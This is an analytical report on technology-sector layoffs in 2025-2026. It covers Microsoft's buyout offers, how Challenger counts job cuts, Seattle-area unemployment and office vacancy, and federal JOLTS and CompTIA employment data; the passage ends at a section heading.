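When Halverson's article appeared in April, Oracle's shares had fallen 25% since the start of the year, Microsoft's 21%, Meta's 11% and Amazon's 7%. Jean Atelsek, an analyst at S&P Global Market Intelligence, told Halverson that everyone had been "full-speed ahead" a year earlier, but that investors were losing patience with the largest technology companies. She thought too little income was reaching the companies spending the money.

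Investors' impatience gives managers a motive to cut costs where they can, but it did not lead them to cut the spending that worried investors. Gerut reported that Melissa Otto, head of Visible Alpha research at S&P Global, expected capital expenditure on technology infrastructure to rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. Otto said investors still wanted to know how the spending would produce returns for shareholders.

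Investors' reactions varied. Meta's free cash flow turned negative in the third quarter, at −$2.1 billion, but its shares rose more than 5% after it reported the results on 21 October. Investors seem to have paid more attention to Meta's 26% revenue growth and new AI products.

A week later the mood was much worse. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported weaker growth than analysts expected and a larger drain on its cash, and its shares plunged the next day. That evening Amazon (2026) announced its highest operating margin ever, 13.9%, and the fastest growth in its cloud business in nearly five years, but its shares still fell by as much as 7% in late trading. Investors were worried about weaker results in retail and advertising as well as AI spending, according to D'Innocenzio and to Herrera (2026), in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*.

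If each job cost $250,000, cutting 30,000 of them would have added nearly one percentage point to that record margin. If the cuts were meant to reassure investors, they did not stop the shares from falling that evening, though the fall might have been larger without the savings.

Amazon's free cash flow over the preceding twelve months fell from $11.2 billion in December 2025 to $1.2 billion in March 2026, −$7.6 billion in June and −$42.4 billion in September. Its later rounds of layoffs were much smaller, whereas one would expect more layoffs as the shortfall grew if Amazon had been cutting jobs mainly to pay for AI. Jassy told investors in October that the company could fund its plans and called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity.

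Announced layoffs across the technology sector also fell, from 87,106 in the second quarter to 26,769 in the third, while capital expenditure at Amazon and Meta kept rising. Companies that had already made deep cuts may have had fewer jobs left to cut. Oracle, whose finances were under more strain than Amazon's or Meta's, was still laying people off in September.

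## Microsoft's layoffs and voluntary retirement offer

Microsoft seems to have contributed little or nothing to the first-quarter total, though coverage of the March report named it. In the Seattle Times, Halverson listed Microsoft with Amazon, Meta and Oracle as companies that had laid off thousands of workers over the past year. Microsoft made its cuts in May and July 2025.

| Announced | Measure | People affected |
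|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Layoffs | 6,000 |
| July 2025 | Layoffs | 9,000 |
| April 2026 | Voluntary retirement offer | about 8,750 eligible, around 3,000 accepted |
| July 2026 | Layoffs | about 4,800 |
| October 2026 | Voluntary exit offer | about 60,000 eligible, fewer than 3,000 expected to accept |

### The 2025 layoffs and the first quarter of 2026

If Challenger counted both of Microsoft's 2025 layoff rounds in full, the company accounted for 57% of technology cuts in May and 69% in July. Both rounds came after the first quarter, so they don't affect the comparison between early 2025 and early 2026.

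The headline of Edwards (2025), *Microsoft lays off 9,000 in AI drive*, linked the July layoffs to AI. Earlier hiring is another plausible cause. Joseph Phillips, an economist at Seattle University, told Fortune that Microsoft had grown from about 144,000 employees in 2019 to about 228,000 in 2024 (John, 2026, *Microsoft’s 60,000-person buyout offer hints at a future with fewer workers*). A company that had grown 58% in five years could easily cut 15,000 jobs for reasons unrelated to AI.

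Microsoft does not appear to have announced a sizeable cut between January and March 2026. The main reason to suspect one is that its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said headcount was lower in the March quarter than a year earlier. HR Dive reported this along with a comment that Microsoft had not disclosed the scale or timing of its "latest cuts". But both 2025 rounds fell within the twelve months Hood was describing, so the decline doesn't imply new layoffs. Halverson, in *Microsoft unveils details of buyout push, offers cash and healthcare*, attributed it largely to the previous summer's cuts. Millward's chronology in *Microsoft Confirms About 60,000 Employees Eligible For Voluntary Exit Offer* (2026) also has no entries between July 2025 and April 2026.

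### The voluntary retirement offer

On 23 April 2026 Microsoft announced the first voluntary retirement program in its 51-year history. About 7% of its US employees were eligible, according to an unnamed person cited in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to About 7% of US Workers* (2026). Microsoft had 125,000 US employees in June 2025, so the usual estimate is 8,750 eligible people.

To qualify, an employee's age and years of service had to add up to at least 70. The offer was open to employees up to level 67 on Microsoft's internal job scale, roughly senior director, except those on sales incentive plans. Microsoft gave staff the detailed terms on 7 May. Employees had until 8 June to decide, and those who accepted would leave on 1 July.

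The cash payment ranged from eight to 39 weeks of base pay, according to an internal summary seen by GeekWire. Employees at level 64 and below received one week's pay for every six months of service, and those at levels 65 to 67 received two weeks' pay. Participants could keep their health coverage for up to five years, with Microsoft paying for the first year. Their unvested stock awards would continue to vest for six months, or for a year if they had at least 24 years of service, and some long-serving employees could keep all their unvested awards.

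The offer's cash payment could be smaller than the severance from Microsoft's past layoffs. A 50-year-old at level 64 with 20 years of service would just qualify and would receive 39 weeks' pay. According to The American Bazaar (2026), past severance packages have included 12 weeks' pay plus two weeks for each year of service, which would give the same person 52 weeks. The offer's health coverage and stock awards would have had to make up the 13-week difference.

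Fortune (2026) reported that Amy Coleman, Microsoft's chief people officer, told employees she hoped the program would let them take their next step "on their own terms, with generous company support". Hood told analysts that she expected the workforce to keep shrinking over the following year.

Coleman wrote in *The latest in our company transformation*, a memo published on 6 July, that more than 30% of eligible employees had accepted the voluntary retirement offer. Millward put the number at around 3,000. Thirty percent of the 8,750 eligible employees would be 2,625, so the true number is probably between 2,625 and 3,000, or slightly higher.

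### How a buyout differs from a layoff

A buyout differs from a layoff in that employees who receive the offer choose whether to leave. The US WARN Act does not count voluntary departures and retirements as job losses, so a genuine buyout normally requires no WARN notice. It also carries less risk of a lawsuit. US law forbids employers to lay off workers aged 40 or over because of their age, but it allows voluntary retirement incentives for older staff. Microsoft could therefore use age to decide who received an offer, though using it to choose whom to lay off would have been very risky legally.

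An employer that offers buyouts can lose people it wants to keep. Fortune noted that buyouts attract under-performers who fear dismissal, but also people who think they can find another good job. Microsoft's eligibility rules reduced this risk but did not remove it.

A buyout also doesn't necessarily eliminate a position. Fortune quoted one explanation for such offers, that a company needs the jobs its people are doing but "maybe at prices that are too high". In that case, the company might replace an expensive veteran with someone cheaper.

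Microsoft expected the program to cost $900 million. For 3,000 people, that would be $300,000 each, about twice what Meta spent on severance per affected employee. The final cost was lower than forecast (Microsoft, 2026). If Microsoft filled none of the positions, 3,000 departures would save $750 million a year, assuming the same $250,000 per job used for the other companies. The program would then pay for itself in little more than a year.

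### Whom Challenger counted in April

Challenger recorded 9,295 cuts under "Voluntary Severance/Buyouts" in April. The other six months from January to July totaled 524, including 361 in March, so one or two large offers probably explain the April figure. Blumenfeld doesn't name the employers.

Microsoft's offer is the best candidate for the source of most of the buyouts counted in April. Its 8,750 eligible employees would make up 94% of the category, and the remaining 545 buyouts would be close to the total for the other six months. If Challenger included Microsoft, it almost certainly counted everyone eligible rather than people who accepted. Employees received the terms only on 7 May, so nobody could have accepted in April, and 3,000 acceptances would have left more than 6,000 buyouts to be explained by other employers.

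Challenger has not confirmed any of this. Government employers announced 9,149 cuts in April, and a large public-sector buyout could also account for most of the category. Microsoft's offer is the likelier explanation only because it is known to have come that month and was almost exactly the right size.

If the inference is correct, Challenger counted around 6,000 people who turned the offer down and kept their jobs. Counting only the acceptances would lower April's technology total from 33,361 to about 27,500, which would still be the sector's second-highest month of 2026. Challenger showed no later correction, and its running total for buyouts had risen slightly, to 9,819, by the end of July.

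The overcount would not have affected April's AI total, because Challenger lists buyouts separately. An overcount of Microsoft's next layoff might affect the AI total.

### The July 2026 layoffs and Microsoft's account of AI

On 6 July, Microsoft eliminated about 4,800 jobs, or 2.1% of its workforce, mostly in its commercial business and Xbox. Coleman wrote that the roles were "not being replaced by AI", though AI was changing how work gets done and could now automate some everyday tasks. She attributed the cuts to changes in customers' needs and Microsoft's business. In the commercial business, for example, the company was placing more of its engineers alongside customers to help them adopt new technology.

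Her account is plausible for Xbox, where revenue from content and services had fallen 10% in the latest quarter. It is harder to assess for the commercial business, which was growing quickly. As with Amazon, the denial deserves some weight because Microsoft itself sells AI tools.

Challenger may have attributed the cuts to AI anyway. It recorded 5,315 cuts in July in Washington state, where Microsoft has its headquarters, which suggests that it counted the whole layoff there that month. If it listed all 4,800 cuts under a single reason, only three had large enough totals: AI (10,970), market and economic conditions (7,960) and closings (6,060). Restructuring, the obvious match for Coleman's explanation, had only 2,815.

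AI is the most likely of the three. Technology companies announced 9,867 cuts in July. If Microsoft's were not attributed to AI, the sector could account for at most 5,067 of the AI-attributed cuts, and at least 5,903 would have come from other industries. Visa's layoff could explain some of those, but all financial companies together announced only 3,157 cuts that month. So many AI-attributed cuts in other industries would also fit poorly with Andy Challenger's remark that such cuts had been limited outside technology.

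This remains an inference, because the firm could have split the cuts between several reasons. If it did attribute all 4,800 to AI, those cuts kept AI at the top of July's table. Without them, AI would have accounted for 6,170 cuts, fewer than market and economic conditions. The firm would also have attributed the layoff to AI even though the employer had specifically denied that AI was taking over the jobs.

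### Headcount

Microsoft had about 228,000 employees at the end of June 2025, according to The American Bazaar, and about 223,000 a year later, according to the company's annual filing. Its US workforce fell from 125,000 to 121,000, accounting for four-fifths of the decline.

The July 2025 layoffs alone covered 9,000 jobs, nearly twice the year's net decline. If nearly all 9,000 people had left by June 2026, Microsoft must have hired about 4,000 more people than it needed to replace everyone who left for other reasons. "They have been hiring while they have been laying people off," Phillips told Fortune.

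The headcount of 223,000 on 30 June does not include the effect of the retirements or the July 2026 layoffs. Employees who accepted the retirement offer were due to leave on 1 July, and Microsoft announced the 4,800 job cuts on 6 July. Together, the retirements and layoffs would reduce the workforce to about 215,000 if the company hired nobody.

Revenue per employee grew quickly over the same year. The investment bank KeyBanc put it at $1.5 million, up from $1.1 million, according to Millward. Microsoft's own revenue and headcount figures show a smaller rise of 20%, from $1.24 million to $1.49 million. Revenue per employee is a poor measure of how much work AI is doing, because a company can sell more computing capacity by building data centers without needing many more staff. Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rose 43% in the June quarter. Spending on research and development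 rose 9% over the year, so there is little sign that Microsoft was cutting back on engineering as a whole.

### The October exit offer

On 26 October Microsoft made a second, much broader offer to about 60,000 employees in the United States, Canada, India and the United Kingdom. It was open to employees up to level 70, and Microsoft disclosed no age requirement. Employees had until early December to decide, and those who accepted would leave on 31 December.

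Microsoft's voluntary retirement offer covered teams working on Copilot, its AI assistant, as well as finance, human resources, Xbox and Windows. It excluded security and some data center staff. Because the offer included some AI teams, it doesn't fit a simple shift of staff from old products to AI.

A spokesperson told Fortune that Microsoft expected fewer than 5% of eligible employees, or under 3,000 people, to accept. Millward calculated that 18,000 would leave if the spring's 30% acceptance rate were repeated. That seems far too high, because the spring offer had better benefits and went to people with long service, many of them near retirement. The October package only matched Microsoft's standard severance, according to Stan (2026) in *Microsoft buyouts*.

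KeyBanc attributed the offer to Microsoft's efforts to protect its profit margins as spending on AI infrastructure rose. Coleman did not mention AI in the memo announcing the offer. If 3,000 people accepted and each job cost $250,000 a year, the saving would add only about 0.2 percentage points to the company's operating margin. KeyBanc's explanation is therefore more plausible if the offer was part of a longer program of savings than if it was a single measure.

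Challenger, Gray & Christmas can't have counted all 60,000 eligible employees in October. Employers announced the fewest October cuts since 2023 (Bramwell, 2026, *U.S. Companies Announce Fewest October Job Cuts in Three Years*), so the total for all industries was below the 55,597 it recorded in October 2024. The technology sector's total was only 5,576.

This casts some doubt on whether Challenger counted everyone eligible in April. The firm may have left the October offer out, or it may have changed its approach because Microsoft published an expected acceptance rate for that offer. If Challenger did count all 8,750 in April, technology cuts fell by more than four-fifths from April to October, even though Microsoft invited nearly seven times as many people to leave in October.

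## Layoffs and the job market in the Seattle area

Microsoft is based in Redmond, near Seattle, and Amazon is based in Seattle itself, so a single announcement by either company can make up most of Washington state's total in the Challenger report. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026) for March lists 22,028 job cuts in Washington in the first quarter, nearly four times the 5,905 of a year earlier. Employers announced 20,747 of them in January and February and only 1,281 in March.

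### How Amazon inflated the Washington total

Amazon's 16,000 job cuts in January almost certainly explain the jump in Washington's total. The cuts were worldwide, but Challenger appears to have assigned them all to Washington, where Amazon is based. If it had counted only Amazon's local cuts, other employers would have had to announce nearly 20,000 in the state that quarter to reach that total.

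FOX 13 Seattle reported in *Tech recession or transition?* that Amazon's WARN notices listed nearly 2,200 local layoffs, about 14% of the company's 16,000 cuts. The share was similar in October 2025, when 2,303 of Amazon's 14,000 cuts were in Washington state, according to *Amazon cuts over 2,300 jobs in Washington* by KUOW, Seattle's public radio station.

Replacing 16,000 with 2,200 would bring Washington's first-quarter total to about 8,200, up 39% from a year earlier instead of the published 273%. The 39% is rough because other entries in both years may also include jobs outside the state.

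Listing cuts by the location of a company's headquarters can also make Washington's total too low when a company based in another state cuts jobs there. Meta, which is based in California, laid off 1,395 people in Washington in May. Axios (2026) reported that this was about 20% of its local workforce, twice the 10% it cut across the company. Challenger would normally have listed all of these layoffs under California.

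Layoffs.fyi's figures for Seattle-area companies also include jobs cut elsewhere. It recorded more than 30,000 job cuts by the area's technology companies in 2025, mostly at Microsoft, Amazon and the rocket maker Blue Origin, according to Axios' *January layoffs shake Seattle tech sector*. Microsoft and Amazon announced about 29,000 cuts worldwide that year, but their Washington notices covered only about 5,500.

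### Local layoffs by company

In *Seattle's smaller tech layoffs are adding up*, Clarridge (2026) reviewed state filings and public reports for Axios and found at least 20 rounds of cuts affecting Seattle-area workers between January and mid-September. The table combines her figures with the January notices that FOX 13 Seattle and Axios reported.

| Company | Washington jobs, January to mid-September 2026 | Main rounds |
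|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 2,700 | nearly 2,200 corporate jobs and 401 from store closures in January; 121 in August |
| Meta | 1,726 | 331 in January; 1,395 in May |
| Oracle | 850 | two major rounds, the second of 359 in September |
| Microsoft | 605 | July |
| T-Mobile | about 475 | close to 400 in January; 77 in late summer |
| Bungie, a game studio owned by Sony | 292 | one round |
| Expeditors, a logistics company | about 230 | one round, in technology jobs |
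| Expedia | 162 | January |
| Qualtrics | 117 | late summer |
| Uber | 93 | late summer |
| Zillow | 91 | late summer |
| TikTok, Salesforce and Google | 186 | late summer |

These cuts total about 7,500. Microsoft's 605 were 13% of the 4,800 it laid off worldwide in July, although Challenger probably counted all 4,800 under Washington. The table excludes about 200 people Zillow dismissed in January over their performance reviews.

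The state's count is similar. *Tech job postings plunge 44% in the Seattle area as competition surges* (Clarridge, 2026) reports that employers filed at least 34 technology layoff notices in the year to 30 September, affecting up to 10,506 workers. Excluding Amazon's 2,303 cuts from October 2025 leaves about 8,200.

Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, estimated that more than 11,000 technology workers in Washington lost their jobs between May 2025 and April 2026. Only California had more, according to *Washington state tech layoffs are second highest in the country* (Nickelsburg, 2026). Microsoft's local cuts in 2025 and Amazon's two large rounds total about 7,700, or 70% of Revelio's estimate, so Washington's high ranking depends mostly on these two employers.

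It is less clear whether 2026 was a worse year than 2025. *Key insights from public labor market data* (2026), which the Workforce Development Council of Seattle-King County updated in October, counted 6,912 King County workers in WARN notices since January. Of these, 4,477 worked in the information sector, a government category that includes software and internet companies and is often used as a proxy for technology. The council found that this was already more than in all of 2025. In January, however, KUOW's *Tech layoffs drive Seattle-area unemployment above 5%* (2026) used the council's index to report nearly 13,000 layoffs in 2025, more than half of them in information.

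Those two statements can't rest on the same measure, because a running total can't fall. The council's count for 2026 was 9,027 workers in "King and other counties" in August, but 6,912 in October. The council probably dropped the workers outside King County and revised its figures for earlier years to match. By the older measure, information layoffs had reached 6,766 by mid-August, close to the total for 2025.

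All these figures are for planned layoffs. Anneliese Vance-Sherman, Washington's chief labor economist, told Clarridge that some of the workers find other positions and that some of the announced cuts had not happened yet.

### Unemployment and technology jobs

Unemployment in the Seattle metropolitan area rose to 5.1% in November 2025, up 1.1 percentage points from a year earlier. Axios (2026) reported that only eight of the 56 US metropolitan areas with more than a million people had a larger increase. The rate reached 5.5% in April 2026, up from 4.4% in April 2025, according to the Washington Employment Security Department's *Monthly Employment Report April 2026* (2026).

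Paul Turek, an economist at the department, told Axios that it was unusual for Seattle's jobless rate to be higher than the state's, and that this had previously happened only in major disruptions such as the Great Recession and the pandemic (*Seattle jobless rate keeps climbing*, 2026).

The Seattle area's unemployment rate was 4.9% in September, the same as a year earlier, according to USAFacts' *What is the unemployment rate in the Seattle, WA area right now?*. That figure is not seasonally adjusted, so it may not be comparable with April's 5.5%. Comparing the same month in different years is safer, and the Washington Employment Security Department's *King County profile* (2026) provides unadjusted rates for the county, which includes Seattle, Bellevue and Redmond.

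| King County unemployment | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.4% | 4.1% | 5.7% |
| March | 4.1% | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| May | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.7% |
| July | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.9% |
| September | 4.2% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

In January, the Seattle area's unemployment rate was 1.6 points higher than a year earlier. By September, it matched the previous year's rate, though it was still higher than in 2024. The statewide rate fell to 4.8% in September after three monthly declines, according to Seattle DJC's *State jobless rate dips to 4.8%* (2026).

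KUOW's headline in January blamed technology layoffs for the high unemployment, but the layoffs can directly explain only part of it. The metropolitan area had about 24,000 more unemployed people in April 2026 than in April 2025. Even if all 11,000 workers in Revelio's estimate lived there and were still looking for work, they would make up less than half of the increase.

King County had 125,500 information jobs in September 2026, only 1,600 fewer than a year earlier, even though the state's layoff notices covered up to 10,506 workers over those twelve months. Technology companies must therefore still have been hiring thousands of people. The county's total employment grew by 1,800 over the same period.

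Fu reports in *Seattle job market is past its ‘golden age’ for tech workers* that information employment in Seattle and Bellevue grew by 13.9% from the start of 2020 to mid-2022, while total private employment grew by 0.3%. Information employment then fell almost every month until the end of 2023, and another dip in 2025 erased the rest of the pandemic gain. Clarridge puts the decline in King County since December 2022 at 12.4%.

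The statewide figures for software alone look worse. Software employment in Washington fell 4%, from 82,300 in May 2025 to 78,700 in May 2026, according to the Washington Office of Financial Management's *June 2026 economic report* (2026). Growth elsewhere in the information sector may have hidden some of that loss.

### Weak hiring and longer job searches

Lisa Simon, Revelio's chief economist, told Nickelsburg that she thinks weak hiring has changed the technology workforce more than layoffs have, and that the hiring rate kept falling every month. She counts about 6,000 technology layoffs a month nationally, up from an average of 2,000 between 2015 and 2019, but said many times more people still work in technology than lose their jobs.

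Vance-Sherman told Clarridge that new hires were now roughly replacing the people who left, rather than adding to growth as they once had, and the Seattle data fit her argument well. "Flat is unusual for this traditionally high-growth sector," she said. During the boom, a company could lay off a few thousand people in Seattle and its competitors would soon hire many of them. The same layoff does more harm when competitors are only filling vacancies.

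Online postings for computer and mathematical jobs in King County fell 44% between September 2022 and September 2026. Over the same period, the number of people from those occupations in the state's unemployment insurance system rose from 900 to 3,747. The number of registered job seekers per posting therefore rose more than sevenfold. September 2022 was close to the peak of the boom, so some decline was likely. But the 3,747 figure excludes people whose benefits have run out, which typically happens after about six months.

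In *Amazon laid-off workers face stagnant job market in Seattle*, Fu reports that Laura Close, a career coach who works mainly with Seattle technology workers, said her clients' job searches used to take four to nine months and now take 12 to 18. People who hire a coach may have more trouble finding work than others, but a search of that length would outlast the usual unemployment benefits by at least six months.

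Some technology workers take jobs outside the field. *From coder to shuttle driver* (Nickelsburg, 2026) describes Daniel DePaolo, a software engineer for 20 years who searched for about seven months and then took a job driving a shuttle for Microsoft employees. Workers like him count as employed, so the fall in the unemployment rate since January does not necessarily mean that technology workers were finding technology jobs.

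Amazon had 2,407 job postings in King County in September, 4% more than in August and the most of any employer. This supports its January statement that it would keep hiring in some areas, but the total doesn't show whether it was refilling the kinds of jobs it had cut. Microsoft's openings, by contrast, fell 46% in a single month in the spring, Nickelsburg reported.

Sara Eide, a regional director at the recruiting firm Robert Half, was more hopeful when she spoke to Halverson in April. She said many employers were hiring but had become more selective, and that talk of a collapse in demand was not yet justified. She cited her firm's finding that 60% of employers planned to add permanent staff in 2026, and said employers needed machine-learning engineers, data analysts and data scientists. Robert Half earns money when companies hire, and the 60% figure does not appear to be specific to Seattle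 or to technology.

The autumn figures mostly support Eide. King County employers posted 35,662 jobs of all kinds in September, about as many as a year earlier, and postings that listed AI skills were up 72%. For an engineer without those skills, though, more selective hiring may feel like a collapse. The new jobs may also be less secure. Megan Slabinski, a regional president at the same firm, told Nickelsburg that more companies were moving full-time positions to contract work.

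Simon found it hard to tell from the data whether AI was driving the layoffs. She suspected that companies were cutting staff or not hiring because they expected productivity gains that had not yet fully arrived. In August, the Seattle Office of Economic and Revenue Forecasts (2026) gave a similar explanation for weak demand for technology workers, and also cited company spending on AI infrastructure.

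### Restaurants and local spending

Information jobs in King County paid an average of $368,655 in 2025, compared with $136,801 for all jobs, so losing one can take a lot of spending out of the local economy. A study commissioned by the Washington Technology Industry Association, which benefits from a high figure, estimated that each technology job supports three others in the state. At that ratio, the past year's loss of 1,600 information jobs would imply 4,800 further losses, but King County's leisure and hospitality employers added 2,100 jobs and the county's total employment rose. Growth in health care and other industries could have hidden some losses linked to technology layoffs.

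Individual businesses near Amazon's offices have had a much harder time. Nasima Akhter, who runs a food truck in South Lake Union, told FOX 13 Seattle that her monthly sales had fallen from $40,000 to barely $12,000. She blamed Amazon's layoffs and its transfers of staff to Bellevue. She lost customers to the transfers even though those workers kept their jobs.

Remote work probably affects downtown Seattle as a whole more than layoffs do. An average of about 145,000 workers came downtown on weekdays in 2025, according to Axios' *Seattle office values plunge even as crowds return* (2026). That was nearly 4% more than in 2024 but only 64% of the 2019 level, which implies a drop of about 80,000 workers since 2019. Amazon's and Microsoft's layoffs in Washington from May 2025 to mid-September 2026 total about 8,800, or 11% of that drop, and many of Microsoft's were probably in Redmond rather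 than downtown.

Food service closures accounted for all the King County WARN notices between late September and the October update, including notices for 135 jobs at Starbucks and 83 at Sidekicks Pub. The council does not give the causes of the closures. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One-third of Seattle's downtown is empty*, points to Seattle's minimum wage of $20.76 an hour as another pressure on small businesses.

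### Offices and the payroll tax

Downtown office vacancy reached 35.6% at the end of 2025, up from 32.3% a year earlier, according to Cushman & Wakefield figures that Lichtenberg cites. The Downtown Seattle Association, a business group, put the rate at 25% for a wider area and more than 32% for the central business district. In August 2026 the property firm CBRE ranked Seattle's vacancy rate the highest of 50 technology markets, according to *Seattle keeps No. 2 spot in closely watched tech talent ranking* (Bishop, 2026).

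Most of this empty space predates the latest layoffs. Vacancy was already above 32% at the end of 2024, months before Microsoft's first large cut of 2025. Amazon has added to the vacancy by giving up about a million square feet of Seattle offices since 2020, as reported in Axios' *Amazon's Seattle workforce dips below 50,000* (2026), while its Bellevue workforce grew to more than 14,000.

Seattle lost about 18,000 jobs between March 2024 and March 2025, roughly 70% of them downtown, while Bellevue gained more than 5,300 (Cook, 2026, *Downtown Seattle lost 13,000 jobs in a year*). The large layoffs that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta announced in 2025 and 2026 can't explain the loss because, according to the city's forecasters, these figures do not yet reflect them.

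The Downtown Seattle Association blames JumpStart, Seattle's payroll tax on large employers. The association's president, Jon Scholes, told GeekWire that Bellevue, which has no such tax, was "a pretty good control group". The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because jobs that Amazon moved from Seattle to Bellevue count as a loss in one city and a gain in the other. Amazon also began expanding in Bellevue before JumpStart existed, after an earlier dispute over a Seattle business tax. Mayor Katie Wilson named remote work, the pandemic and changes in the technology industry as other causes. In September she proposed freezing the city's tax rates.

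So far the layoffs have hurt Seattle's revenue less than one might expect. JumpStart revenue grew 12.7% in 2025, the year of Microsoft's largest local cuts, and exceeded the October forecast by $20.4 million, according to the Seattle Economic and Revenue Forecast Council (2026). The outlook for 2026 is weaker. The city expected to collect about $388 million, less than it had previously forecast, partly because of the loss of high-paying jobs. In the spring it cut its three-year forecast by more than $50 million.

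Ten companies paid 73% of the tax in 2025, and its revenue depends on their share prices and headcount. When shares rise, the remaining employees' stock awards are worth more, so the city can collect as much from a smaller workforce. In August the city's forecasters expected higher share prices to offset most of the effect of the layoffs, but warned that those prices were very uncertain.

Sales tax is a poor measure of the damage because the state recently extended the tax to more services. Seattle's sales tax obligations rose 9.8% in the first five months of 2026, but 5.6 percentage points of that came from the information and business services sectors as a result of the extension. The remaining 4.2 points are slightly less than the area's 4.9% inflation in the year to April, so sales outside the newly taxed services probably did not grow in real terms. Restaurants, hotels and entertainment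 added 0.7 points, while construction, which has suffered from high interest rates and low demand for offices, subtracted about half a point.

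## What independent employment data show

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency that publishes the monthly US jobs figures, also runs the monthly Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS). The survey asks a sample of workplaces how many people they hired, how many quit and how many they laid off or dismissed, but it doesn't ask the reasons for layoffs. Poleg's *Layoffs, trailing 12 months* describes the layoff figure as a measure of "employer-initiated separations, not announced job cuts".

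JOLTS covers departures that have already happened at US workplaces, so it avoids several problems with Challenger's count, such as plans that may change and jobs abroad. But JOLTS also counts people fired for poor work and short-term staff whose jobs end, and because it relies on a sample, small changes may be noise.

### Layoffs in the information sector

JOLTS has no technology category. The closest category is the information sector, which combines software publishers and internet companies with telecommunications, film, broadcasting and newspapers. BLS classifies each workplace by its main activity, so Dell's factories and Amazon's warehouses fall outside the sector, as do firms that write custom software for clients.

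The table shows the sector's monthly layoffs as a percentage of its employment. The rates come from YCharts' *US Layoffs and Discharges Rate* (2026), a financial data site's copy of the official series, and the yearly averages are calculated from the monthly rates. The rates are not seasonally adjusted, so the fairest comparison is between the same months of different years.

| Year | January | February | Monthly average for the year | Challenger's technology cuts, first quarter |
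|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 102,391 |
| 2024 | 0.8% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 42,442 |
| 2025 | 1.4% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 37,097 |
| 2026 | 2.5% | 2.0% | — | 52,050 |

The rate stayed high in March 2026, at 2.4%. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reports that this was up from 1.3% a year earlier, the largest increase of any sector.

A single month's rate means little, since the rate was also 2.5% in January 2022, when technology companies were still hiring heavily. The sector's rate rose by half a percentage point from February to March, but BLS's *Table 5* (2026) shows that a rise of less than 0.7 points could be due to sampling error.

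The increase over a year earlier is more convincing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 11* (2026) gives 0.8 points as the smallest twelve-month change that was statistically significant in September 2026. If the threshold was similar at the start of the year, the increases in January (1.1 points), February (0.9) and March (1.1) were all significant. Layoffs in the information sector almost certainly rose in the first quarter of 2026.

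The rise in layoffs was also larger than Challenger's figures suggest. The sector employs about 2.7 million people, so the three monthly rates imply roughly 190,000 layoffs in the quarter, around 80,000 more than a year earlier, while Challenger's technology total rose by 14,953. The 80,000 is a rough estimate and includes some people who worked in film or newspapers, but it suggests that Challenger's report leaves out many layoffs.

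Challenger's report and the federal data mostly covered different layoffs. Dell's workplaces are largely outside the information sector, and most of the 11,000 jobs it cut were gone before the quarter began. Many of the affected Amazon employees had until late April to find another role, so they could not yet have been counted as layoffs. The federal figures therefore support the claim that technology layoffs rose, but the increase they show came mainly from other employers.

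Challenger counted about twice as many technology cuts in the first quarter of 2023 as in the first quarter of 2026, but the JOLTS rates for January and February were lower in 2023. This may be partly because many of the 2023 announcements came from large companies and included jobs abroad and people who left months later.

Layoffs in the sector then eased. The seasonally adjusted rate was 2.0% in June, 1.4% in July, 1.5% in August and 1.7% in September, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 5. Layoffs and discharges levels and rates by industry and region*. There were 46,000 layoffs and discharges in September, against 38,000 a year earlier, a difference well within sampling error.

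Layoffs across the whole economy did not rise comparably. The national layoff rate was 1.1% in September 2025 and 1.0% in September 2026. It was still 1.0% in October, near its historic low, according to Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026).

### Unemployment and employment among technology workers

Unemployment among technology workers was 3.9% in March 2026, up from 3.8% in February, while the national rate fell from 4.4% to 4.3%. IT Brew took the technology figure from CompTIA, which sells IT training and certification and calculates the rate from BLS data. The 0.4-point gap between the two March rates was small for a field whose workers usually find jobs easily.

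The gap between the technology and national unemployment rates then widened. The technology rate fell to 2.9% in June and 2.8% in July, when the national rate was again 4.3%, according to CompTIA figures reported by CBINEWS (2026), a Chinese IT trade site. The technology rate fell even though technology companies had announced 87,106 job cuts in the second quarter, their highest quarterly total of the year.

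The two measures can diverge because they cover different people. Challenger's technology total counts everyone a technology company cuts, including recruiters and salespeople. CompTIA's rate covers technology occupations in every industry, so it includes a programmer at a bank but not a recruiter at Microsoft. It also counts people as unemployed only if they are out of work and looking for it. A software engineer who takes a job driving a shuttle, as one did in Seattle, counts as employed in another occupation. A new graduate who has never had a job doesn't raise the rate either, because they have no previous occupation.

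The number of people working in technology occupations fell by about 26,000 in July, yet the unemployment rate for those occupations also fell. CBINEWS takes this as a sign that displaced technology workers were finding new opportunities quickly. They may have been, but if those opportunities had been in technology, employment there would not have fallen. Some people probably moved to other kinds of work or stopped looking for work.

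Employment at technology companies rose by about 3,700 in July, mostly in cloud infrastructure, data processing, information services and chip manufacturing. In August, technology companies cut staff while technology occupations grew across the economy, according to CompTIA's *Technology occupations grow across US economy despite staffing pullback at tech companies* (2026). In early December, CompTIA's *Technology workforce grows outside the tech sector* (2026) again found that the growth in technology jobs was at employers outside the sector, and reported that hiring was well ahead of the previous year's.

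CompTIA benefits when people believe that technology is a good career, so its upbeat commentary deserves some skepticism. Its figures are still useful for understanding the layoffs, because the technology sector can shrink without the profession shrinking. This happens when a bank or manufacturer hires an engineer whom a technology company has let go.

White-collar employment fell by about 700,000 between April 2023 and the autumn of 2026, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The report's main estimate, summarized in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), is that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued.

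The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the 1.5 million figure assumes the earlier trend would have continued. The researchers name higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring as possible causes besides AI.

### The Stanford payroll study

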